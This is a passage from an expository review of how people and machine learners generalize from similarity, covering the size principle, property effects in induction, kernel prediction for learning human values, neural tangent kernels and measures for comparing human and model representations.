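The remaining term, P(*x* | *h*), depends on where the examples come from. Shepard assumed that an example happens to fall in the region, in which case the term is the same for every hypothesis that includes the example. Tenenbaum and Griffiths argued that learners often do better to treat examples as drawn at random from the things that have the property. For *n* examples, the term is then 1/|*h*|^*n*, where |*h*| is the size of the hypothesis. Smaller hypotheses therefore have an advantage that grows with every example. This is called the *size principle*.

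Suppose the doctor sees three healthy patients with levels of 60, 61 and 62. The shortest interval that includes them has length 2, and one that extends five units further on each side has length 12. The size principle favours the shorter interval by a factor of 6³, or 216. If the levels are instead 30, 50 and 60, the two intervals have lengths 30 and 40, and the factor is only about 2.4. A learner should therefore be more cautious about generalizing beyond the examples when they are tightly clustered than when they are scattered.

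Seeing levels of 61 and 62 should therefore make the doctor less confident that 70 is healthy, even though both are closer to 70 than 60 is. A model that adds up similarity to the known healthy patients predicts the opposite. Making distances count for more as examples accumulate could repair the model. The size principle implies this adjustment, but nothing in the similarity model justifies it.

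People can generalize differently from the same examples, depending on what the examples represent. A student who hears that 60, 30 and 50 fit a mathematical rule will probably think 80 is more likely to fit than 47, since 80 is also a multiple of ten. A doctor who sees the same numbers as hormone levels should favor 47, since it lies between two of them. Their judgments differ because the student is considering mathematical properties and the doctor is considering ranges of values.

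If similarity judgments depend partly on generalization, the Bayesian account can also explain Tversky's finding that they are sometimes asymmetric. Each plausible hypothesis that includes *x* but not *y* weakens the inference from *x* to *y*. Hypotheses that include *y* but not *x* have no effect on this inference, because the example *x* rules them out.

There is also experimental evidence for the size principle. Tenenbaum had people estimate the healthy levels of two biochemical compounds from examples, and they generalized more widely along the dimension on which the examples varied more. According to *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, the case for the principle as a general law is far from conclusive, partly because earlier tests needed extra assumptions. The paper applied a more direct method to a varied collection of datasets, and the results supported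 the principle.

The weak point of the Bayesian account is its prior. The examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 fit both "multiples of ten up to 100" and "multiples of ten up to 100, except 20 and 70". The second rule has eight members rather than ten, so the size principle favours it by a factor of (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4, yet hardly anyone would choose it. The account can match people's judgements only by giving the second rule a very low prior. It doesn't explain why people find that rule so implausible, so Goodman's problem now applies to the priors instead of to similarity. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested that evolution and earlier learning both contribute, but left the question open.

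### How the property affects the inference

Many experiments on generalization use short arguments about animals. In 1975 Lance Rips asked adults to imagine an island on which every member of one species had a new contagious disease and to estimate what proportion of another species would have it. As Heit reports, people made stronger inferences from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears, because rabbits and dogs seemed more alike. They also made stronger inferences from typical animals, such as bluejays, than from less typical ones, such as geese.

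Daniel Osherson and colleagues turned findings like these into a model in 1990. It gives the strength of an argument as

strength = α · similarity + (1 − α) · coverage

Similarity here means how close the conclusion is to the nearest animal in the premises. Coverage is how well the premises represent the smallest familiar category that includes every animal in the argument. It is the average similarity of that category's members to their nearest premise animal. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* gives the example of arguing that all birds have some property. Evidence about crows and ducks supports this conclusion better than evidence about crows and blackbirds, because crows and blackbirds resemble the same birds and leave much of the category uncovered.

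Coverage explains why adding a premise can weaken an argument. People thought bees were more likely to need magnesium to reproduce when they learned that flies do than when they learned that both flies and orangutans do. Adding orangutans doesn't change the similarity between bees and the closest premise, flies, but it widens the category from insects to animals, which flies and orangutans cover poorly. If similarity is 0.8 in both cases, coverage drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and α is ½, the argument's strength falls from 0.75 to 0.55.

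The model nonetheless gives each pair of animals one fixed similarity, whatever the property, so it can't produce the reversal that Heit and Rubinstein (1994) found with hawks, chickens and tigers in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*. In their first two experiments, people made the strongest inferences when the property and the animals' similarity were both anatomical or both behavioural.

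Osherson and colleagues had mostly used "blank" properties, chosen so that people would know almost nothing about them. Their model could therefore be right about what people do when the property gives no guidance. But people can recognize the type of a property even when it is unfamiliar. For example, most people don't know how many chambers a hawk's liver has, but they know that the number of chambers is an anatomical property.

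People also switch only partly between the two kinds of similarity. In a third experiment, Heit and Rubinstein collected separate ratings of how similar the animals were in anatomy and in behaviour, and checked which ratings predicted people's inferences. Only anatomical similarity affected inferences about anatomy, but both kinds affected inferences about behaviour. People may rely on anatomy by default and fail to set it aside, much as kind still affected judgments of size in the round-objects experiment. Anatomy could also be useful evidence about behaviour, since an animal's claws and teeth are related to how it feeds.

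Four-year-olds already consider which property they are generalizing. In one study that Heit describes, Charles Kalish and Susan Gelman told children a fact about an unusual object, such as a pair of glass scissors. When the fact was about what the scissors were used for, the children tended to extend it to metal scissors. When the fact was that the scissors would fracture in very cold water, they tended to extend it to a glass bottle. Even infants of 10 to 12 months can change what they base a generalization on. According to Medin and colleagues, infants generalized by function if they had seen that the bottom of a cup helps it hold things, while infants without that experience went by overall similarity.

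Foods are a useful test because people group them in more than one familiar way. A bagel is a kind of bread and also a breakfast food, like eggs. In the seven studies of *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) compared categories based on the type of food with categories based on when people eat it. People could use both for a wide range of inferences. They preferred to generalize from bagels to other breads when the property concerned a food's biochemistry, and to other breakfast foods when it concerned how people use the food.

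When people sorted the foods freely, they relied mainly on type. Groupings such as breakfast foods and snacks came to mind less readily than types such as vegetables, but more readily than categories people make up for the occasion. The property being generalized can therefore lead people to use a grouping they would not have chosen by default, if they know that grouping well enough.

Experts know more ways to group things in their field than novices do. In 2003, Patrick Shafto and John Coley compared how commercial fishermen and university students generalized properties from some marine creatures to others. The students relied on similarity for both diseases and unfamiliar properties. The fishermen also relied on similarity for unfamiliar properties, but for diseases they considered which creatures eat which, since a predator can catch a disease from prey it doesn't resemble.

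Differences between experts and novices can look like differences between cultures. Heit describes a study in which Itza' Maya adults in Guatemala often did not treat two dissimilar species as better evidence than two similar ones when the property was a disease. One person reasoned that if two kinds of tall palm had a disease, the shorter palms beneath them could easily catch it. The Itza' did prefer varied evidence when checking the quality of several bags of corn. They chose to inspect one cob from each of two bags rather than two from the same bag. Julia Proffitt, Coley and Douglas Medin later found that tree experts around Chicago reasoned about trees much as the Itza' had reasoned about mammals, which suggests that domain knowledge matters more than culture.

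### Where a fixed distance fails

A fixed distance also predicts people's choices about photographs less accurately than one that changes with context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used data from people who saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. From each answer, the researchers made sets of three images, each containing the two chosen images and one the person had passed over, and used models to predict the odd one out. A model that let the central image change how much each direction in the embedding counted had up to 15% higher accuracy than one that used fixed similarities.

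In one set, the central image was a deer and the other three were a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. People rejected the canoe, as did the model that took the deer into account, while the fixed model rejected the dog and kept the two vehicles. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because people had chosen the images for their resemblance to the central one, which the fixed model wasn't given. The flexible model is also an imperfect model of human attention, because it can stretch the space in any direction, while people, as Born and colleagues point out, seem to shift attention only among certain established dimensions.

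Some inferences are hard to explain by similarity even when the weights on different features can change. Edward Smith, Eldar Shafir and Osherson asked people whether German shepherds can bite through barbed wire. People found the conclusion more convincing after learning that poodles can do it than after learning that Dobermans can. Yet Dobermans are more like German shepherds overall, and giving more weight to strength and ferocity, which seem to be the relevant features, makes the two breeds even more similar.

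The obvious explanation is that if a poodle can bite through wire, any stronger dog can. The Bayesian account can represent this with hypotheses of the form "every dog at least this strong". If a poodle can do it, the threshold is no higher than a poodle's strength, so German shepherds can too. If a Doberman can do it, the threshold could still be just above a German shepherd's strength. Another explanation, from Heit, is that people silently add to the evidence a dog they already believe can do it, such as a Rottweiler. A poodle and a Rottweiler are then more varied evidence than a Doberman and a Rottweiler. On that view, the model of Osherson and colleagues might fit this case, though it would still need a different similarity measure for the hawks.

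How people generalize also depends on what they think causes a property. Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to generalize from ex-convicts to war veterans when told that many ex-convicts are hired as bodyguards than when told that many are unemployed. Both arguments involve the same two groups, but people can explain both groups' work as bodyguards by their toughness and experience of fighting, whereas ex-convicts and veterans may be unemployed for different reasons.

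## How a learner's similarity structure determines its predictions

Shepard and Nosofsky used similarity to describe how people and animals generalize. In machine learning, kernel prediction uses similarity to estimate values for new cases. The calculation is simple enough that we can work out how much changing one similarity score shifts the learned value.

### From similarity scores to an estimate

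Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's feedback. It has received a penalty of −1 for taking a coin from a shopkeeper and another −1 for refusing to pay a taxi driver. It now has to estimate the feedback for leaving a café without paying, which it has never done.

One simple method adds up the old penalties, each multiplied by the old action's similarity to the new one. If both similarities are 0.6, the estimate is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1.2. But this method double-counts evidence when the old actions resemble each other. It even gets the old actions wrong. If taking the coin has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.2 to cheating the driver, the estimate for taking the coin is −1.2, although the known penalty was −1.

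Kernel prediction avoids this by first finding a weight for each old action, so that the weighted similarities reproduce the feedback exactly:

1 · α₀ + 0.2 · α₁ = −1

0.2 · α₀ + 1 · α₁ = −1

Both weights are −0.83. The robot multiplies each weight by the similarity between its old action and the new one, and adds the results: 0.6 × (−0.83) + 0.6 × (−0.83) = −1.0.

The same procedure for any number of cases is

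ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y

Here y lists the feedback, K is the table of similarities among the training cases, and K* lists the similarities between the training cases and the new one. Multiplying y by K⁻¹, the inverse of K, gives the weights, and multiplying the weights by K*ᵀ adds up the weighted similarities. If the feedback is noisy, the learner shouldn't reproduce it exactly, so *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) adds a constant to each training case's similarity to itself. A constant of 0.8 would shrink the robot's estimate to −0.6.

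In this formula, only y depends on the feedback. K and K* contain everything the learner assumes about how one case bears on another, so two learners can receive the same feedback, fit it perfectly and still make different predictions about the café.

### Which errors in similarity do the most harm

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths use this formula to ask what happens when a learner's similarities differ from its teacher's. With two training actions that are equally similar to the new one, the formula reduces to

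ŷ = c_g(y₀ + y₁)/(σ² + c_p)

where c_g is the similarity between each old action and the new one, c_p is the similarity between the two old actions, and σ² is each old action's similarity to itself, which is 1 here. The table compares a robot that shares its owner's similarities with two robots that each have one similarity wrong by 0.5.

| Robot | c_p | c_g | Estimate for leaving the café without paying |
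|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the owner's similarities | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.00 |
| Underrates the similarity of old to new | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| Overrates the similarity between the old actions | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.71 |

All three robots received the same two penalties and fit them exactly. But if leaving without paying also brought a benefit worth 0.5, the robot that estimates −0.17 would leave without paying and the other two would not. An error in c_g matters more because c_g multiplies the whole estimate, while c_p only affects how much the learner discounts overlapping evidence. Wynn and colleagues conclude that misaligned similarities between old and new cases do more harm than equally misaligned similarities among the old cases.

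This isn't always true when the old feedback conflicts. If the owner had approved of one action (+1) and penalized the other (−1), the estimate would be (c₀ − c₁)/(σ² − c_p), where c₀ and c₁ are the new action's similarities to the approved and penalized actions. With c₀ = 0.6, c₁ = 0.1 and c_p = 0.2, the estimate is 0.63. Lowering c₀ by 0.5 moves it to 0, but raising c_p by 0.5 moves it further, to 1.67. Whether the robot predicts approval or a penalty still depends only on c₀ and c₁, because σ² − c_p is positive for any two distinguishable actions.

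More feedback doesn't necessarily correct a wrong similarity. With *n* training cases that are all equally similar to one another and to the new case, the estimate is

ŷ = c_g · Σy/(1 + (*n* − 1)c_p)

This formula follows directly from K*ᵀK⁻¹y. The paper prints a different general formula, which does not reduce to the two-case result. Suppose every penalty is −1, c_p = 0.2, and the owner sees the new action as being as similar to the old ones as they are to one another, so the right c_g is also 0.2.

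| Number of penalties | Estimate with c_g = 0.2 | Estimate with c_g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 25 | −0.86 | −0.22 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.25 |

The learner with the right similarity approaches −1, while the other never gets past −0.25. Real feedback is more varied, and a penalty for something the learner already treats as close to the new action would help. But someone would have to choose examples that the learner treats as close, and these may not be the ones that seem close to a person.

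### Learning people's values

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation with 50 imaginary actions. They gave each action a moral score, computed similarities from the scores, and then corrupted the similarities by replacing some scores with random ones. In more than 2,300 runs with three types of kernel learner, learners with less corrupted similarities earned more reward, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.75. Learners whose similarities were corrupted badly enough did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. This is mainly a check on the mathematics, since the uncorrupted similarities were computed from the correct answers.

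The main experiment used similarities from people and language models. The 50 actions were now short descriptions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper, paying for a cup of coffee, or refusing to tutor a student who had greeted another tutor. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, with about 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, loyalty, enjoyability and difficulty.

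Each learner used the similarities from one of 20 language models as its kernel. For 1,000 turns it chose among ten actions drawn from a set of 25, and its reward was the human rating plus a little noise. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. The kernel stayed fixed throughout, so the learner could change the values it assigned to actions but not which actions it treated as alike.

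None of the models was very close to the human similarities. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest. Some of the gap may exist because people rated how similar two actions were, while the GPT models rated how related they were. Even within this narrow range, learners whose kernels were closer to human similarity usually chose better among the held-out actions. The table gives the correlation between a kernel's agreement with people and the learner's average score on the held-out actions, for three of the ten scales.

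| Scale | Agreement over all pairs | Agreement among the training actions | Agreement between training and held-out actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

Agreement between training and held-out actions was the best predictor on every scale except difficulty, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.77. Agreement among the training actions had correlations from 0.27 to 0.54. These results match the algebraic prediction for cases where the feedback agrees.

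A correlation across 20 models could arise because better models are both more human-like and more useful in other ways. To address this, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones. Performance improved for every model, which is stronger evidence that the similarities themselves made the difference.

The results for safety during learning are less clear. On the morality scale, learners with more human-like kernels earned more reward while learning, but they also chose slightly more actions that people had rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just under 50, and that these learners chose far fewer of the worst actions.

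They also showed nine chat models the earlier actions and rewards in text and had them choose actions directly. For these models, the correlation between human-like similarity and average reward was only 0.1. The models rarely chose a bad action, presumably because their developers had already trained them on human preferences, so there was little difference in reward for similarity to explain.

Difficulty was the exception. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how hard an action is depends too much on the person for a shared similarity structure to help. Another possibility is that people compare actions by something other than difficulty when asked how similar they are without being told in what respect. Yet a learner that used the human similarity judgments averaged 66 for difficulty on the held-out actions, compared with 43 for a learner that compared descriptions by length. Human judgments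 therefore seem to contain some information about difficulty, and the models may have matched them mainly in other respects.

### Why no kernel suits every task

Wynn and colleagues included the length kernel as a control. The table shows average scores, out of 100, for the length kernel and human similarity when the reward was either morality or description length.

| Kernel | Reward | While learning | On held-out actions |
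|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Human similarity | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

Each kernel was better at learning the reward it suited, but neither did well on the held-out descriptions when the reward was length. The length kernel's low score there is odd, since it was made for the task. Wynn and colleagues report that the length kernel was very sensitive to how the actions were divided, and that in further runs it usually matched or beat the human kernel.

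No kernel can be best for every task. Suppose the world contains only the orange and the baseball, and a learner receives a value of 1 for the orange. If the similarity between the two objects is *s*, kernel prediction gives the baseball a value of *s*. The baseball's true value is also 1 in one possible task and −1 in another. Simon and colleagues measure success by *learnability*, which is the true value times the predicted value, averaged over the objects. Learnability is (1 + *s*)/2 for the task in which the objects match and (1 − *s*)/2 for the task in which they differ. These add up to 1 whatever *s* is, so a kernel that does better on one task must do worse on the other.

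Simon and colleagues proved that this holds generally. For any kernel that fits its training data exactly, learnability summed over a complete set of independent tasks equals the number of training examples. If the kernel allows for noise, the total is lower. In a test with ten points on a circle and ten tasks, the sum matched the number of training examples exactly for kernels and approximately for wide neural networks.

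The theorem gives every task in the set equal weight, but people care about some tasks far more than others. A kernel can therefore be good for most of what people want, and human similarity helped with nine of the ten values. But ratings of morality, fairness, honesty and integrity probably overlap a great deal, so those nine are not independent tests. A learner that has to handle both the packer's task and the grocer's needs some way to change its kernel, or to include the task in what it compares.

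### Similarity inside a neural network

Neural networks don't usually come with a table of similarities, but a similar calculation describes how they learn. A network's output for an input *x* depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions. The gradient ∇f(*x*) lists how much the output would change if each parameter increased slightly. When the network trains on *x*, it adjusts each parameter in proportion to that parameter's entry in the list. Other inputs use the same parameters, so the output for another input *x′* changes too:

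change in f(*x′*) ≈ −η · e · ∇f(*x*) · ∇f(*x′*)

Here η is the size of the training step, and e is the size and direction of the error in the output for *x*. The product of the two gradients is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If it is large and positive, correcting the output for *x* pushes the output for *x′* the same way. If it is zero, the output for *x′* hardly changes, and if it is negative, that output moves the other way. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named this product the neural tangent kernel.

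In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) measure how similar two inputs are to a network by the gradient product, scaled for the size of the gradients. They argue that comparing outputs is less informative, since a network can give two inputs the same output for different reasons. In a simple network, the gradient product compares the activations for the two inputs but weights each one by its effect on the output, so a shared feature adds nothing to the similarity if the output doesn't depend on it.

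In one of their examples, a network learned to align maps of buildings with satellite images. The training maps were badly aligned, with a median error of 18 pixels, but repeated rounds of training and realignment reduced the error to 3.5 pixels. They attribute this to the network in effect averaging the labels of images it treats as similar, so that random mistakes cancel out. By the same logic, a mistake shared by all the similar images would not cancel out.

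In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) trained a network for one step on an image of a handwritten 4, then checked its predictions for other digits. The network became more likely to call a 9 a 4, while its predictions for a 0 hardly changed. People also see a 4 as more like a 9 than a 0. In ordinary training the network also sees labelled 9s, which correct the mistake, and Ren found that the pattern gradually faded during training. If a kind of input never appears in training, there are no labelled examples of it to correct such mistakes.

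The same formula appears in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, the tendency of language models to turn down harmless requests along with harmful ones.

The description so far covers a single training step. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, a network's kernel stays constant throughout training. If such a network trains to completion on squared error, its prediction for a new input is K*ᵀK⁻¹y, where the similarities are the gradient products, plus a correction for its random starting outputs. A very wide network therefore generalizes in nearly the same way as the robot with its table of similarities.

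The kernel also determines what such a network learns first. Suppose it trains on both the orange and the baseball, which have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 1 to themselves. The part of the error that the two objects share shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.8, and the part that differs between them shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.8. The network therefore learns what they have in common nine times as fast as it learns how they differ. If training stops early, the network may still treat them alike even though their training labels differ.

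### When training changes the similarities

The infinite-width result is limited as an account of task-relative similarity, because in the limit the kernel depends only on the network's design and on how its starting parameters were drawn. Training can't make size matter more and kind matter less. But real networks are finite, and their features, the properties of the input that their internal layers respond to, change as they learn.

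A network with four parameters is enough to show the difference. Code size as +1 for small and −1 for large, and kind as +1 for produce and −1 for human-made, and let the output be

f = *pq* · size + *uv* · kind

The product of the gradients for two objects is then

(*p*² + *q*²) · size · size′ + (*u*² + *v*²) · kind · kind′

The brackets work like attention weights, but they depend on the parameters, so they change during training. If all four parameters start at 0.5, both weights are 0.5. The orange and the baseball match in size and differ in kind, so their similarity is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The orange's similarity to the pumpkin is also 0. If we then train the network on the orange, the baseball, the pumpkin and the bowling ball to put small objects on the left and large ones on the right, *p* and *q* grow towards 1, while *u* and *v* shrink towards 0. The weight on size therefore approaches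 2 and the weight on kind approaches 0. As a result, the orange's similarity to the baseball rises towards 2, and its similarity to the pumpkin falls towards −2.

A kernel computed before this training would wrongly predict that a later correction to the network's output for the orange would not change its outputs for the baseball and the pumpkin. Recomputing the kernel after training would correctly predict the effects of the next small step, but by then the network has already learned the task.

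How much the kernel changes during training depends on the network and the task. Jacot and colleagues compared networks with 500 and 10,000 units per layer. After 200 training steps, the wider network's kernel had barely changed, while the narrower network's had visibly grown.

The kernel may change little during fine-tuning, since a pretrained language model may need only a small adjustment to do a new task. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small model by current standards, using 16 or 64 examples per label. They computed the kernel before fine-tuning and used it to predict the answers. On 12 tasks it consistently reached at least 90% of the accuracy of actual fine-tuning. Good accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning works the same way, so they also checked whether the model's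 outputs changed roughly linearly with its parameters and whether its gradients stayed about the same. Eight tasks passed all the tests. The thresholds were fairly generous, since a linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The kernel's success depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, they added a phrase with a blank for the model to fill in, much as it had done in pretraining. With 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3% on one such task and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. When the task was to sort questions by type, the added prompt was just a colon, and the kernel scored 56.0% while fine-tuning scored 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a poor prompt forces the model to change more during fine-tuning, which makes its original similarities a less useful guide.

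Developers can also deliberately keep a model close to its starting point. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values and prove a limit on how far the fine-tuned model can depart from kernel prediction. A very strong penalty improves the kernel approximation but can leave the model worse at the new task, because its parameters can't change enough.

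Predicting which cases will change most may not require a fixed kernel. In Ren's experiments with digits, the gradient products changed greatly in size during training, but after an erratic start their ranking stayed fairly stable, so a 9 remained among the digits most affected by training on a 4. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that earlier work found similar stability when fine-tuning language models. If the ranking holds, similarities measured before fine-tuning could indicate which new cases will change most, though not by how much.

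## How similarity structure is measured in models

Researchers can measure a model's similarity structure by asking the model to compare things, as they would ask a person, or by comparing the activations that those things produce inside the model.

### Asking for comparisons

The simplest method is to ask for a similarity rating for every pair of items. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 46 round objects would need 1,035 ratings. But people use rating scales differently, as *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) points out, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

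Choices avoid this problem because they have no scale. In an *anchored triplet*, someone sees a reference item and picks which of two others is more similar to it. In the *odd-one-out* task, they see three items and pick the one that fits least well. Picking the pumpkin from an orange, a baseball and a pumpkin amounts to making two anchored choices: the orange is closer to the baseball than to the pumpkin, and the baseball is closer to the orange than to the pumpkin. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025) note in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* that this conversion works only if the judgments don't depend on context. Tversky's experiments with faces and countries suggest that they sometimes do.

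In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) built a public website where people saw two pairs of words or images and chose the pair that was more similar in meaning. Over three months, 115 volunteers made 25 choices each. The researchers then tested 12 embedding models, which turn words or images into lists of numbers, by checking which pair each model gave more similar lists. The seven text-only models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of word comparisons. The five models that handle both text and images agreed with people on 52% to 57% of comparisons overall. Random guessing would agree on about 50%.

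These scores are hard to interpret because people often disagreed with one another. When exactly two people answered the same question, they gave the same answer 52.8% of the time. If a share *p* of people prefer one pair, two people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.528 when *p* is about 0.62. A model that always gave the majority answer would therefore match only about 62% of individual answers. Most of the questions with two answers probably mixed words with images, since the word-only questions had about nine answers each. The models scored 52% to 56% on mixed questions, where the highest achievable score is probably about 62% rather than 100%.

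### Turning choices into a map

To make an embedding from triplet choices, an algorithm gives every item a position and works out how probable the observed choices would be. For a reference item *i* and options *j* and *k*, it assumes that

P(choose *j*) = f(D_ik − D_ij)

Here D is the squared distance between two items, and f rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the distances are equal. The algorithm then moves the points to make the observed choices more probable. Researchers hold back some choices (20% in Studdiford and colleagues' study) to check that the map predicts choices it wasn't fitted to.

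Any of the 46 objects can be the reference for any two of the other 45, which makes 45,540 possible questions. Researchers don't have to ask them all, because each answer limits the possible answers to others. According to work that builds on *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016), the number of judgments needed for *n* items in *d* dimensions grows in proportion to *d* · *n* · log *n*. For a single dimension, this is consistent with sorting, which takes roughly *n* · log *n* comparisons for *n* items.

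For 46 items in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × 46 × log₂ 46, or about 508. Studdiford and colleagues collected about five times as many judgments, roughly 2,500, for each method they tested. The formula shows only how the number of judgments needed grows, so accuracy on held-out choices is the better guide to whether there are enough data. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) collected 3,600 human judgments about 30 items. Their three-dimensional map predicted 75% of the held-out choices, which matched the average agreement between people.

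An algorithm will produce a map even when no map fits the data. Suppose most people match the orange to the baseball rather than the pumpkin, the baseball to the pumpkin rather than the orange, and the pumpkin to the orange rather than the baseball. No symmetric distance can place each object closer to its match than to the alternative. Victor and colleagues use such cycles to test for symmetry before fitting a map. They also warn that stretching the distances without changing their order leaves the choices the same but can change how many dimensions the map needs.

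### Comparing activations

To measure similarity inside a model, researchers give it each item as input and record the activations at a chosen layer, which is one stage of the computation. They often compare two lists of activations, *x* and *y*, by their *cosine similarity*:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*)/(|*x*| |*y*|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of activations is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In language models, activations tend to share a large common component that hides the differences between items. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If these are the only two items, subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average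 over all words to remove this shared component.

The individual numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in another's, or to anything in a person's answers. Researchers therefore compare how each system arranges the same items. Suppose people who judge by size produce a map with size as the first coordinate and kind as the second, and size counts for more:

- orange (−2, 1)
- baseball (−2, −1)
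- pumpkin (2, 1)
- bowling ball (2, −1)

A model places the same objects at (−1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (1, −2), so a difference in kind separates them more than a difference in the other feature.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and baseball | 2 | 4 |
| Pumpkin and bowling ball | 2 | 4 |
| Orange and pumpkin | 4 | 2 |
| Baseball and bowling ball | 4 | 2 |
| Orange and bowling ball | 4.47 | 4.47 |
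| Baseball and pumpkin | 4.47 | 4.47 |

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the two columns. Researchers often replace the distances with ranks first, so that only their order matters. If ties share an average rank, the people's ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, the model's are 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5.5 and 5.5, and the correlation is 0.5. All of this agreement comes from the last two pairs, which differ in both size and kind. Without ranking, the correlation is −0.16.

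*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, starts from products instead of distances. Each system's positions are first centred so that they average zero. The product for two items is then found by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results, which gives a table K for people and L for the model. Linear CKA is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over every entry in the tables. Here it is 128/272, or 0.47.

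*Procrustes* analysis shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. Studdiford and colleagues report the result as

R² = 1 − (squared distance left over)/(squared distance of the human points from their centre)

In the example, the best fit shrinks the model's map to 0.8 of its size. This leaves 7.2 of the original 20 units of squared distance, so R² is 0.64.

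*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both systems, averaged over the items. With *k* = 1, the overlap is 0, because the orange's nearest neighbour is the baseball for people and the pumpkin for the model, and the nearest neighbours of the other three objects also differ.

Finally, researchers can fit a linear transformation, which can rotate the space and stretch each dimension separately. Doubling the model's coordinate for size and halving its coordinate for kind reproduces the human map exactly.

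| Measure | Score for the same two maps |
|---|---|
| RSA on distances | −0.16 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.47 |
| RSA on ranks | 0.50 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.64 |
| R² after a free linear map | 1.00 |

The perfect score shows that the model has the information people use, but not that it gives size and kind the same importance as people do. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms: a CKA near 1 guarantees a good linear fit, but a good linear fit doesn't guarantee a high CKA.

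### Layers, widths and items

Real models rarely differ as neatly as these two maps, so the measures can agree more often than the example suggests. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested this with vowels, which have a known arrangement based on the resonances of the vocal tract. The study compared this arrangement with 27 representations of speech. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 similarly, and the correlations between their rankings were at least 0.94. Without the untrained networks and other controls, which left 16 representations, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

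The choice of items mattered more. Pretrained models beat simple sound measurements by 0.0545 on English vowels. But if two researchers each picked five vowel categories at random, their estimates of this gap would differ by 0.146 on average. The rankings of the 16 representations from two such sets correlated at only 0.31, compared with 0.92 for sets of 20. The results of a study with few items may therefore depend more on which items were chosen than on the models.

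Researchers also have to choose a layer, and there is no standard choice. Linhardt and colleagues found that agreement with people rose fairly steadily through most of one language model but had two separate peaks in another. Many studies try every layer and report the best. This favours deep models, because they have more chances to score well by luck. In the vowel study, choosing the best layer accounted for 46% of the deep models' reported advantage over single-layer representations.

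Layers with many activations can also inflate the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be well above zero even for unrelated random data, and that this chance level grows with the ratio of activations to items. The problem could be severe for small sets of objects. A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations, about 78 times the number of round objects (46). For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of the number of activations.

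Their remedy is to shuffle the items in one system, so that the orange in one might be paired with the pumpkin in the other, and recompute the score. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data exceed no more than 5% of the time. A raw score *s* then becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. If a study reports the best-scoring layer, each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best layer.

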